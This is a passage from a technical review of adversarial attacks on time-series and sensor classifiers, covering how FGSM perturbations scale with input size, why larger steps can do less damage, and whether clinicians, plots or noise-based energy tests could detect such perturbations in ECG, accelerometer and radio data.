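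If the weights keep a fixed average size *m*, the shift is ε*mn*, as Goodfellow and colleagues state. But the clean score also grows with *n*. For independent readings with mean zero and unit variance, and weights of equal size, its standard deviation is *m*√*n*, so the shift grows only as ε√*n* relative to the clean score. The illustration uses weights of size 1/√*n*, which keep this standard deviation at 1. Tanay and Griffin consider a clean score that grows in proportion to *n*, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant. This is roughly what happens when a model adds up correlated readings.

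They tested their objection with a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s. They trained it once on 28 × 28 pixel images and once on the same images enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with a little random noise added. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. To misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an energy norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, although the large images have 51 times as many pixels.

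Interpolated pixels are close copies of their neighbours, so this result applies to inputs that get larger without gaining much information. Sampling a slowly changing signal ten times as often similarly adds readings but little new information. If a linear model averages those readings, the higher sampling rate alone should not make a given ε more harmful.

Neural networks do not always average such copies. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but vulnerability rose with the number of inputs. The sum of the absolute gradients, which multiplies ε in the straight-line estimate, grew with √*n*.

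Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had predicted this growth from the weights a network has before training. Programmers usually start a network from random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, *n*, which keeps signals about the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight is then about 1/√*n* in size, and the sizes of *n* such weights add up to about √*n*. Goodfellow and colleagues had not accounted for the weights shrinking as *n* grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √*n* result for common feedforward networks before training and confirmed it by experiment after training. Their proof does not cover residual networks, the type that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked on time series.

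Both experiments enlarged images with near-copies of existing pixels, but only Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that image size had an effect. This is probably because Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier learned smooth weights, which averaged the copies, whereas a network starts with random weights, which respond to differences between them. Exact copies never differ in the training data, so ordinary training does little to remove that response. The effect weakened and eventually disappeared when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used stronger regularisation, which penalises sensitivity to the input during training.

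Tanay and Griffin describe a similar problem, in which a classifier's decision boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt leaves accuracy almost unchanged but brings the boundary so close to the data that a small step can cross it. In their experiments, too, strong regularisation reduced the problem.

More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution photographs to four sizes, so the larger images contained real additional detail. They trained separate networks at each size and measured the distortion needed to make each network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This distortion tended to fall as image size increased. For a ResNet-50 network with a denoising step, tested on photographs of seeds, the mean squared change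 fell from 0.000071 at 64 pixels per side to 0.000018 at 400. The typical change per pixel halved, while the number of pixels rose 39-fold. If the change had shrunk in proportion to 1/√*n*, it would have fallen to about a sixth.

They used an iterative attack and the energy norm, so the figures do not translate directly into FGSM budgets. They also leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. For time series, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues observed that networks trained on short series were harder to fool. This fits the pattern, but their datasets also differed in many other ways.

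### How linear a network is over the step

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave almost linearly because designers make them that way to ease training. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. A network built from such units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and changes at the border to the next.

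In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every such border along a straight line. They applied it to the line between an image and an FGSM version that the network labelled differently. The line crossed many pieces, whereas the linear explanation in its strictest form would require both ends to lie in the same piece. It also tended to cross more pieces than a line of equal length in a random direction. On one of their image datasets, the median ratio of FGSM to random crossings was 1.36 for an ordinarily trained network, although about a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more crossings than their random counterparts.

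This refutes the idea that a network is exactly linear between an input and its altered version. Sotoudeh and Thakur accept that the explanation would still hold if the network had many linear pieces with almost the same slope, so they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line. They found an average error of more than 250%. In these networks, the straight-line estimate poorly predicts how far the loss rises.

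FGSM can still succeed when that estimate is poor, because it only needs enough of the gradient signs to be right. Suppose that in the 500-reading illustration, an attack with an ε of 0.1 gets 60% of the signs right and 40% wrong. The wrong signs cancel two thirds of the right ones, leaving a net 20% of the readings to shift the score by 0.45 standard deviations. That flips 34.5% of decisions, as many as a perfect attack with an ε of 0.02. The average gradient error can also be 250% without any wrong signs. This would happen if every gradient grew to three and a half times its original size and kept its sign, and FGSM would then do more damage than the estimate predicts.

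Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found evidence that the gradient at the unperturbed input still explains much of a network's vulnerability to attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several defences and attacked them with an iterative method, using perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradients predicted its vulnerability almost one to one, regardless of the defence. Gradients were also much larger on test images than on training images, so measuring them on training data would understate the risk.

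Together, the two studies suggest that steep slopes, rather than linearity itself, make a network vulnerable. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along a line than ordinary networks. The resistant networks were more linear yet more robust, which is possible if their slopes are gentle.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list the linear account among several proposed explanations and add a geometric one. They estimated the number of independent directions in the set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of 3,072, whereas real photographs of a class vary in only about 20. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to any input, including images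 of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets tended to be more robust. This evidence, too, comes entirely from images.

### Why random noise of the same size does so little

The flip rates for random signs are low because a random pattern rarely lines up with the weights. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved more generally that random noise has to be about √*n* times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change the label of a linear classifier with *n* inputs. The same holds for a non-linear classifier if its decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. They measured size by the energy norm, but the illustration gives the same ratio for the max norm, since FGSM shifts the score by ε√*n* and random signs typically shift it by ε.

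In an example from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as adversarial noise to change the output of a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied partly random perturbations, where the attack searches for the worst case only within a randomly chosen set of *m* directions. The perturbation must then be about √(*n*/*m*) times as large as the unrestricted worst case. An attack confined to 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation only ten times as large, so a perturbation can be far more harmful than noise without being perfectly aligned with the gradient. In tests on four image networks, the measured sizes were on average within 10% of the √(*n*/*m*) prediction.

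A model can therefore pass a test with random noise but fail one with FGSM at the same ε. Similarly, Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with random changes of +ε or −ε in every pixel lowered the deeper MNIST network's error under FGSM only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on FGSM examples lowered it to 17.9%.

### Decisions with a wide margin

Even if every change to the input pushes the model's output in the same direction, the label stays the same when the total shift is smaller than the margin. Suppose a phone lies either face up or face down, so that one accelerometer axis reads about +1 *g* or −1 *g*, and a linear model classifies its position by the sign of the average reading. FGSM shifts that average by exactly ε, so it cannot change the label until ε reaches about 1 *g*, however many readings the window holds.

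Tanay and Griffin built a similar case with images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half. An attack had to turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and changing it further produced a convincing member of the other class. Tanay and Griffin concluded that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional input is not enough to produce adversarial examples.

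A small ε can change the output when each reading contains only a little information about the class. Suppose a machine has two states. Readings average +0.1 standard deviations in one state and −0.1 in the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A single reading identifies the state correctly 54% of the time. A linear model that sums 500 readings is right 98.7% of the time, because the small differences add up while much of the noise cancels. FGSM shifts every reading by ε toward the wrong state, and these shifts also add up. Accuracy falls to 87% at an ε of 0.05, to 50% at 0.1 and to 1.3% at 0.2.

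In this example, accuracy falls to chance at ε = 0.1, which is half the difference between the two states in each reading. A longer window would not change this value, but it would let a model be accurate when the difference per reading is very small, and a very small ε is then enough to hide that difference.

The example also shows that a flipped label is not always a model error. At an ε of 0.2, FGSM lowers every reading from the first state by exactly the difference between the two states. The altered recording then has the same statistical distribution as a genuine recording of the second state, so no classifier could tell them apart. This violates Goodfellow and colleagues' condition that ε should leave the correct label unchanged. An ε of 0.2 is large relative to the information that distinguishes the classes, even though it may look small relative to the noise in each reading.

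### Why a larger step can do less damage

For a linear classifier, increasing ε can only move the score further in the harmful direction. A neural network can behave differently because FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and follows it for the whole step. The gradient may change along the way, so increasing ε past some point may lower the loss again.

The invented figures below describe a two-label classifier whose loss along the FGSM direction is 0.2 + 24ε − 240ε². The straight-line estimate includes only the first two terms.

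| ε | Straight-line estimate of the loss | Actual loss | Probability given to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 45% |
| 0.08 | 2.12 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 82% |

The predicted label is wrong at an epsilon of 0.05 but correct again at 0.10, because the larger step moves the input past the region that the model misclassifies.

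*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of this kind in an image network trained on FGSM examples with a fixed ε of 8/255. The training had failed through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network resists FGSM at the training budget but not iterative attacks. The network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 and was high again at 6/255. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same reversal, with larger FGSM steps doing more damage than smaller ones before the failure and less afterwards. Both results concern image networks after this particular failure, so they do not show how often overshooting occurs in ordinary models or in models for sensor data.

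Curvature near the input can also make FGSM step in a poor direction. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, notes that sharp curvature there can hide the direction in which the loss rises most. Two remedies are to move the input a short random distance before computing the gradient, or to use an iterative attack. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers aimed for speed rather than the best possible perturbation.

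A tester can check whether the gradient stayed valid by computing it again at the altered input and comparing the two directions. Teymourian and colleagues make this comparison during training, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A value near 1 means the direction has hardly changed. They found that a sharp drop towards zero is an early sign of catastrophic overfitting. For small steps, the gap between the cosine and 1 grows with the square of the step size, so doubling ε roughly quadruples it.

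Overshooting can also make a model's accuracy under FGSM rise as ε grows. Its true worst-case accuracy cannot rise, because a budget of 0.10 permits every perturbation that a budget of 0.05 permits. If a plot of FGSM accuracy against ε rises, the larger step has missed harmful perturbations within its budget.

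## Whether a person could see the change

A person looking at the data may or may not notice a perturbation that changes a model's output. The same sensor readings can be shown to a cardiologist as a paper trace, shown to an engineer as a line on a screen, or never viewed by anyone.

### What "invisible" means

Whether a change is invisible depends on the observer and the test as well as on ε. A complete claim includes the observer, the test, the false-alarm rate (the share of unaltered recordings that the observer wrongly flags), and an upper limit on the share of altered recordings that the observer flags. For example, a report might claim that a technician who views ten-second windows on a fixed scale, and who flags 5% of unaltered windows, flags at most 10% of windows altered with an ε of 0.02.

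The false-alarm rate matters because an observer can catch every alteration by flagging every recording. Someone who flags 30% of altered recordings and 30% of unaltered ones cannot see the change. In a side-by-side test, where the observer picks the altered recording from a pair, the baseline for comparison is the 50% they would get right by guessing.

The test also needs enough recordings, because an observer who flags none of 20 altered recordings might still have a true detection rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

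Researchers use "imperceptible" for at least three different outcomes, and each needs its own test.

| Outcome | What happens | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | The observer does ordinary work and sees nothing unusual | Mix altered recordings into routine work without a warning |
| Not distinguishable | The observer looks for the change and cannot find it | Show the original and the altered recording together and ask which is altered |
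| Noticed but not thought suspicious | The observer sees something odd and blames an ordinary cause, such as a loose electrode | Ask what caused anything unusual and what the observer would do about it |

A person who cannot pick the altered recording from a pair is unlikely to notice the change in routine work. But even a change that is easy to see next to the original may not raise suspicion in routine work. For example, staff in a busy clinic may attribute a jagged heart trace to muscle tremor.

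The relevant observer depends on who might alter the data. *ECGadv* (2019), a paper on attacks against heart-signal classifiers, considers a cardiologist who has access to patients' recordings and a financial motive to change them. The cardiologist already knows about the change, so the relevant observer is whoever reviews the cardiologist's claims.

### Data that nobody looks at

When readings go straight from the sensor to a model, no person sees them, so a change of 500 °C is as invisible as a change of 0.01 °C. Invisibility therefore cannot justify a perturbation budget, because it does not rule out any larger one.

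The observer can instead be an instrument, an automatic check, or a person who might look at the data later, such as an engineer who opens the log after a fault. If none of these applies, the tester needs a different reason for the budget, for instance the size of the sensor's ordinary errors.

### Jagged edges on smooth and noisy traces

People read some signals as plots, and on a plot the shape of an FGSM perturbation matters as much as its size. If two neighbouring readings move in opposite directions, the difference between them changes by 2ε. A run of readings that all move the same way shifts as a block, with an edge at each end.

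A smooth wave in standardised units that takes 100 readings to complete one cycle changes by at most 0.09 from one reading to the next. An ε of 0.1 can add a jump of 0.2 between neighbouring readings, more than twice that. If the signal also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, neighbouring readings typically differ by about 0.7, so a jump of 0.2 is hard to see.

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, propose a measure of smoothness that puts numbers on this difference. It is the average of

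$$(x_{t-1} - 2x_t + x_{t+1})^2$$

over the series. A straight line scores zero, and a higher score means a more jagged trace. If the signs of the perturbation vary independently from reading to reading, the perturbation adds 6ε² to the average, which is 0.06 when ε is 0.1.

| Signal | Score before | Score after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth wave | 0.000016 | 0.060 | About 3,900-fold |
| Same wave with noise | 1.50 | 1.56 | 4% |

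The budget is the same in both rows. A real FGSM perturbation often has longer runs of the same sign, which lower the score but produce visible blocks.

A single changed value can also be easier to see in a line plot than in a photograph. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heart signal by the same 37.72%. The pixel was hard to find, while the altered reading stood out as a spike. They call this a toy case, and part of the difference arises because the photograph has many thousands of pixels while the heart signal has only about a hundred readings.

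### Plot scale and zoom

Whether a person can see a perturbation can depend on the plot's vertical scale. Suppose a chart is 300 pixels tall and covers values from −3 to +3 in standardised units, so that one unit is 50 pixels. An ε of 0.1 then moves a reading by 5 pixels, and can add a jump of 10 pixels between neighbouring readings that move in opposite directions. If one faulty reading stretches the axis to ±30, the largest added jump shrinks to a single pixel.

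Horizontal zoom also affects whether a viewer can see the change. An hour of readings taken 50 times a second contains 180,000 values, so each column of pixels on a chart 1,000 pixels wide represents 180 of them. If the software draws every value, a smooth signal that has been altered appears as a band about 10 pixels thick. Averaging the values in each column removes most of the perturbation, because the ups and downs cancel. The remaining change is typically less than half a pixel if the perturbation's signs are independent from one reading to the next. When the viewer zooms in to two seconds, the readings are 10 pixels apart and each jump is individually visible.

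A viewing test's result applies only to the scale, time span and drawing method that the tester used. Electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, are easier to test in this respect because clinics conventionally draw them with 10 millimetres of height per millivolt and 25 millimetres of width per second. On that scale, a budget of 0.01 millivolts moves the line by 0.1 millimetres. Accelerometer traces and plant signals have no such convention, so testers have to choose a scale and report it.

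### Smooth perturbations on the UCR archive

In a 2019 paper, Ismail Fawaz described the FGSM noise on a heart recording as imperceptible. But in 2023, Pialla and colleagues, including Ismail Fawaz, wrote that attacks borrowed from image research are "readily perceptible" in time series because they leave sawtooth patterns and spikes. They set out to remove these jagged edges.

Their smooth gradient method searches for a perturbation *r* that minimises

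$$-\mu\,D_{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+r)\big) + \alpha\|r\|_2 + \lambda\sum_i |r_i - r_{i+1}|$$

The first term rewards a large difference between the model's output probabilities before and after the change, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (*D*_KL). The second term penalises the energy norm of the perturbation, and the third penalises each change between consecutive values of the perturbation. The researchers set the weights of the three terms, μ, α and λ, to 1. The formula does not limit how much any single value can change, so the method has no ε.

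Pialla and colleagues attacked InceptionTime, a neural network for classifying time series, on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, a standard collection. For comparison, they ran the basic iterative method with an ε of 0.1 and 1,000 steps. They found the two attacks about equally successful across the archive, and the smooth perturbations had less energy on most datasets. But the smooth attack succeeded less often than the same method without the third term on almost every dataset, and on two datasets they examined more closely, a heavier smoothness penalty produced fewer altered series that fooled the network.

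The evidence that people would miss the smooth perturbations is much weaker than the evidence that the attack works, because it consists of the researchers' own inspection of a few plots. They took one series from the Beef dataset that every attack had caused the classifier to misclassify, and plotted it after each attack. They circled the sawtooth patterns left by the other methods and judged only the smooth perturbation unnoticeable. They also displayed some altered digits that people had written in the air in front of a motion sensor, and saw no difference from the originals. They knew which traces were altered, and they recruited no observers.

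In their Beef example, the smooth perturbation was the one they could not see, even though it had the largest energy norm of all those plotted. Using energy to rank the attacks by how hard they are to see would have put it last.

A smooth perturbation, unlike a jagged one, also carries the risk that it looks natural because it resembles a real signal, perhaps one from another class. Pialla and colleagues checked for this on about 20 datasets by giving each altered series the label of its most similar unaltered series. On most datasets the labels largely stayed the same. On three, including a set of pedestrian counts from Melbourne, every altered series received the same label, and the researchers concluded that the true class had changed. This nearest-neighbour rule can make mistakes, so the class may not have changed, but a tester still cannot assume that an unnoticed perturbation preserves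 the correct label.

### Electrocardiograms and clinicians

ECG researchers have tested visibility with trained readers. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. Projected gradient descent left square-wave edges that no heart produces, so they smoothed the perturbation by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, over windows of 5 to 19 readings. They then searched for the perturbation that was most effective after this smoothing.

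An average cannot exceed the largest value averaged, so the smoothed perturbation stays within the same max-norm budget. Han and colleagues give that budget as 10, without a unit. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that the network had originally classified correctly.

Two specialists, one of them an expert in the heart's electrical system, then took two tests. In the first, they looked at 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and decided whether both showed the same type of rhythm. On average, they judged the rhythm type to be the same in 246.5 pairs and different in the other 1.4%. This supports the claim that the correct diagnosis stayed the same, but it does not show that the specialists failed to see the change, because two recordings can look different and still show the same rhythm. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to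 be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reported the 1.4% as a sign that the clinicians "were not as easily fooled", which is fair only as a description of their diagnoses.

The second test did measure visibility. The specialists saw 100 pairs for each attack and tried to tell the altered recording from the original.

| Attack | Correct answers in pairs | Altered recordings flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate (calculated) |
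|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 5% |
| Smoothed perturbation | 62% | 11% |
| Projected gradient descent | 95% | 75% |

The last column is a conversion based on a standard model from signal detection theory. The model assumes that an observer's impression of a recording follows a bell curve and that the perturbation shifts the whole curve. The specialists did not take a signal detection test.

If the unsmoothed examples also used the budget of 10, then how easily people could see perturbations with the same ε depended on their shape. In that case, the max-norm budget alone is not enough to determine whether a cardiologist would notice the change.

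The 62% also doesn't support the researchers' claim that the smoothed examples are "indistinguishable" from the originals. The heart-rhythm expert was right 65% of the time and the other specialist 59%. If each judged all 100 pairs, a person who was only guessing would score 65 or more about once in 570 attempts, and 59 or more about once in 23, so at least one of the two could probably see a difference. The journal version, Han, Hu and colleagues' *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020), goes further in its abstract and describes the examples as "invisible to human expert evaluation". The figures support the narrower claim that two specialists, comparing each altered trace with its original, picked the altered one 62% of the time. In a clinic there would be no original to compare with, so the detection rate would probably be lower.

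Later ECG research sometimes includes unchanged meaning in the definition of an attack. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, a paper on making ECG classifiers harder to mislead, defines adversarial attacks as small perturbations that "do not change the semantic content" of the input. That requirement is sensible, but a tester still has to check whether a particular ε meets it.

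### Numerical stand-ins for the eye

Recruiting cardiologists is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for a number that could replace their judgment. Wang and colleagues report two. One is the perturbation ratio, which divides the size of the perturbation by the sum of the data's ranges at every time step. The range at a time step is the difference between the highest and lowest values in the test set. If the size of the perturbation is the sum of its absolute changes, the ratio for FGSM is ε divided by the average range.

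Wang and colleagues ran FGSM with an ε of 0.3 against recurrent networks, which process a series one reading at a time, on ten datasets from the UCR archive. It succeeded on 72.12% of the series at a perturbation ratio of 37.13%. A ratio of 37% means that FGSM moves each reading by more than a third of the range found at that point in the series. The success rate and ratio are trimmed averages that leave out the highest and lowest dataset. The ratio varied from 8% to 72% between datasets at the same ε because the data had different ranges. In their plot of an altered heart signal, Wang and colleagues saw "obvious distortion".

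The ratio measures the size of a perturbation but not its shape. A sign step that alternates between up and down has the same ratio as one that raises the entire trace by ε. Wang and colleagues suggest that perturbations above 15% may be easy to detect, and they treat ratios below 10% as excellent, but they did not derive either threshold from tests with people.

Their camouflage coefficient compares the altered series with whole classes of data:

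$$C = \frac{\|x^* - m_i\| / d_i}{\|x^* - m_j\| / d_j}$$

Here *x*\* is the altered series, *m*ᵢ is the average series of its original class, and *m*ⱼ is the average series of the class the model now assigns. The distances *d*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ describe how widely each class spreads around its average. A value below 1 means the altered series still lies closer to its original class. FGSM averaged 1.08, so by this measure a typical altered series was closer to the wrong class than to its original one.

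The coefficient can miss visible changes because its formula does not include the original recording. Suppose a smooth series of 100 standardised readings lies at a distance of 5 from its class average. An ε of 0.1 gives a perturbation with an energy norm of 1. If the perturbation is at right angles to the line between the series and the average, the distance grows only to 5.10. The coefficient would hardly change, although the trace now has jagged edges.

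Wang and colleagues compared the coefficient with human judgments. They showed 65 volunteers altered heart signals with plots of whole classes and asked them seven questions in each of two studies.

- In one study, the volunteers decided whether a series altered by TSFool, the researchers' own attack, fitted its original class or the wrong class better. The original class received 258 of 455 votes and the wrong class 164, and the rest were neutral. For two of the seven series, most volunteers chose the wrong class.
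- In the other, they decided whether a series altered by TSFool or one altered by projected gradient descent fitted the original class better. TSFool received 396 of 455 votes and won all seven questions.

In the second result, the volunteers may have responded to the size of the perturbations rather than to whatever the coefficient adds. TSFool's average perturbation ratio on this dataset was 4.4%, compared with 9.2% for projected gradient descent. Neither study tested whether a series looked altered, and neither included FGSM. The studies therefore provide some evidence that the coefficient tracks how well a series fits its class, but none that it predicts whether a person would notice the change.

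TSFool also has a rule that follows the signal's roughness more closely. It divides the average difference between neighbouring readings by ten to get what the paper calls an "imperceptible distance". This gives about 0.006 for the smooth wave described earlier and about 0.06 for the noisy version. A budget of 0.1 exceeds both. The rule suits line plots better than a single ε for all signals, but the factor of ten is a guess that the study did not test on viewers.

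Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, try to make the change harder to see by controlling where it occurs and how fast it oscillates. Their attack puts most of the perturbation into the short stretch that best distinguishes the classes. It then splits the perturbation into waves of different frequencies, removes the slowest quarter and scales up the rest to restore the energy. They reason that viewers easily spot a shift in level, but that fast oscillation looks like noise.

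Pialla and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, since their method penalises fast oscillation. Numerical measures of visibility disagree in the same way. Gu and colleagues scored each attack by the strength of its slow components, where a higher score is supposed to mean a more visible change. For InceptionTime on heart signals, FGSM and the smooth gradient method of Pialla and colleagues both scored 5.17, and the new attack scored 2.41. By that measure, the perturbation that Pialla and colleagues could not see is as visible as an FGSM perturbation.

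Both arguments can be right for different signals. Fast oscillation stands out on a smooth wave but disappears in a noisy trace. A slow drift may be easy to see on a steady signal but hard to see on one that already wanders. Visibility depends on whether the original signal varies in the same way as the perturbation, and a score computed from the perturbation alone doesn't account for this.

Gu and colleagues did not test whether people could see the change. They chose a budget of 0.25 because the attack's success rate levelled off around that value, and wrote that it ensures "a high degree of imperceptibility". They based this claim on the energy norm, on a distance that allows for stretching in time, and on the strength of the slow components. In their formulas, the budget is a limit on the energy norm, but the energy norms they report for their own attack run from about 4.6 to 15. The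 two figures must therefore be on different scales, so a reader cannot tell from the 0.25 how far the line on a plot would move.

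## Whether instruments and automatic checks could detect the change

When a human viewer cannot judge whether a change is noticeable, testers usually compare the budget with the sensor's quantisation step or its noise. Both comparisons make sense for a single reading, but they are much less informative when a model or an automatic check combines hundreds of readings.

### Changes smaller than one quantisation step

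The thermometer described earlier records to the nearest hundredth of a degree, so a change of 0.002 °C is a fifth of a quantisation step. If the true temperature is a steady 21.001 °C and there is no noise, rounding removes the change, and the thermometer records 21.00 both before and after it.

The result differs if the signal contains noise spread uniformly over one step, from −0.005 to +0.005 °C. The thermometer then records 21.01 °C whenever the noise lifts the temperature above 21.005 °C.

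| | Readings at 21.001 °C | Readings at 21.003 °C | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | All 21.00 | All 21.00 | None |
| Uniform noise over one step | 10% are 21.01, the rest 21.00 | 30% are 21.01, the rest 21.00 | +0.002 °C |

With noise, the average reading rises by exactly 0.002 °C. This holds at any starting temperature because the chance of rounding up equals the temperature's distance from the level below, measured in steps. Among 500 readings, the number at 21.01 °C rises from about 50 to about 150, far more than chance would explain.

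Audio engineers deliberately add such noise, which they call dither. Without it, as Lipshitz (1992) explains, the input fully determines the rounding error. Wannamaker shows that dither can make chosen statistical properties of the error, such as its average, independent of the input, though this increases the total noise. A sensor's own noise has the same effect. If it follows a bell curve, a standard deviation of half a step brings the error in the average below 0.3% of a step. The example accelerometer has noise of about 11 steps, so a model that combines many readings loses almost no information to rounding.

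This weakens the precision argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made for a small budget. In a noisy signal, many changes smaller than one quantization step can together affect the recorded data, because they alter how often each level occurs. A model that estimates a temperature from 500 readings should respond to those altered counts.

Even without noise, a perturbation smaller than one step can change the reading. At a true temperature of 21.004 °C, adding 0.002 °C moves the reading from 21.00 to 21.01 °C, a change five times the budget. A fifth of all starting temperatures are close enough to a rounding boundary for this to happen.

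All of this concerns changes to the temperature or to the voltage that represents it. Most FGSM tests instead alter the stored numbers after digitisation, which are often 32-bit floating-point values that can represent differences of about 0.0000001 near 1. The stored reading of 21.00 becomes 21.002, a value the thermometer cannot produce. A check that every reading is a whole number of steps would expose the change, unless calibration or filtering had already produced values between those steps.

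A tester can make the altered file pass this check by rounding it again, but then every change below half a step disappears, and a change of 0.6 steps grows to a whole step. Noise no longer helps the smaller changes survive, because it acted before the first rounding and each stored value now sits exactly on a level.

### Below the noise floor

Noise can hide a change in one reading without hiding it in the whole record. Suppose a defender can predict the signal and subtracts the prediction from each reading. The residuals *r*ᵢ that remain are noise with a standard deviation of *s*. An energy test adds up their squares:

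$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{r_i^2}{s^2}$$

For an unaltered record, *T* has a mean of *n* and a standard deviation of √(2*n*). FGSM changes each residual by +ε or −ε, so its square becomes *r*ᵢ² ± 2ε*r*ᵢ + ε². The middle terms tend to cancel because the noise is positive as often as negative. The ε² terms are always positive, so they add up. The mean of *T* therefore rises by *n*(ε/*s*)², which in units of the test's own standard deviation is

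$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{s}\right)^2$$

The table applies this to 500 readings with *s* = 0.2. It also gives the score shift for the equal-weight linear classifier from the earlier illustration.

| ε | ε as a share of *s* | Shift in the model's score | Shift in the energy test | Records flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.16 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 1.12 | 1.0 | 25% |
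| 0.1 | 50% | 2.24 | 4.0 | 97% |

All three budgets are below the noise floor, yet the energy test detects the largest one almost every time. It mostly misses the smaller ones because its statistic shifts in proportion to ε², while the model's score shifts in proportion to ε. The test ignores the signs of the individual changes, which make those changes add up in the score. At ε = 0.05, FGSM flips about 74% of decisions in the earlier illustration, while the test flags only a quarter of the altered records.

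A longer record lets the test detect smaller perturbations, but the gain is slow. The test detects an ε of about 0.12 half the time with 50 readings, 0.066 with 500 and 0.036 with 5,000. This threshold shrinks with the fourth root of the number of readings, so detecting a budget one tenth the size takes 10,000 times as many readings.

The calculation assumes white noise, meaning that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the others. It also assumes that the defender knows *s* exactly. An ε of 0.05 raises the average energy by 6.25%, but so does noise that is 3% stronger than the defender believes. A longer record doesn't help distinguish the two, because both effects grow at the same rate.

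The most demanding assumption is that the defender can predict the signal. The example accelerometer's noise is about 0.0023 in standardised units, so an ε of 0.02 is almost nine times the noise and would be obvious when the device is lying still. But nobody can predict a walking person's acceleration that precisely, so *s* has to include the prediction error, which may be many times larger than the datasheet noise.

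A defender who knows the model can do better than the energy test. Against a linear classifier, FGSM always uses the same pattern of signs or its reverse. If the defender multiplies each residual by its sign in that pattern and adds up the results, the changes accumulate as they do in the model. For an ε of 0.02, this sum shifts by 2.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for the energy test, and the defender flags 61% of altered records instead of 7%. For a neural network, the pattern depends on the input, so the defender would have to estimate it from the altered record.

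### Radio signals and the perturbation-to-noise ratio

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson introduced the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR), the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise, and called a perturbation "(quasi) imperceptible" if this ratio is at most 1. When every value changes by ε, the PNR is (ε/*s*)², the same quantity that appears in the energy test.

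They attacked a network that identifies a signal's modulation, the way a transmitter encodes data on a radio wave. The dataset contains 220,000 simulated signals of 256 numbers each, with 11 kinds of modulation. The attack stepped along the gradient itself rather than its sign, as FGSM does. It tried every possible wrong label and searched for the smallest step that changed the answer. At each of the three noise levels shown, perturbations about as strong as the noise could make the network misclassify every signal. Perturbations with a tenth of the noise power or less still reduced its accuracy considerably.

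A PNR of 1 does not guarantee that a perturbation will escape detection. With 256 values, it shifts the energy test by about 11 standard deviations. Lowering the ratio to 0.1 reduces the shift to about 1.1. A receiver that has to work out the modulation cannot run this exact test, because it does not know the transmitted signal and so cannot subtract it. It can measure the total power, but if the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, a perturbation with a PNR of 1 raises the total by 9%, which ordinary changes in reception could easily hide.

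*Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) still uses this definition, a PNR below 1, and proposes a defence that includes adding random noise to the training data.

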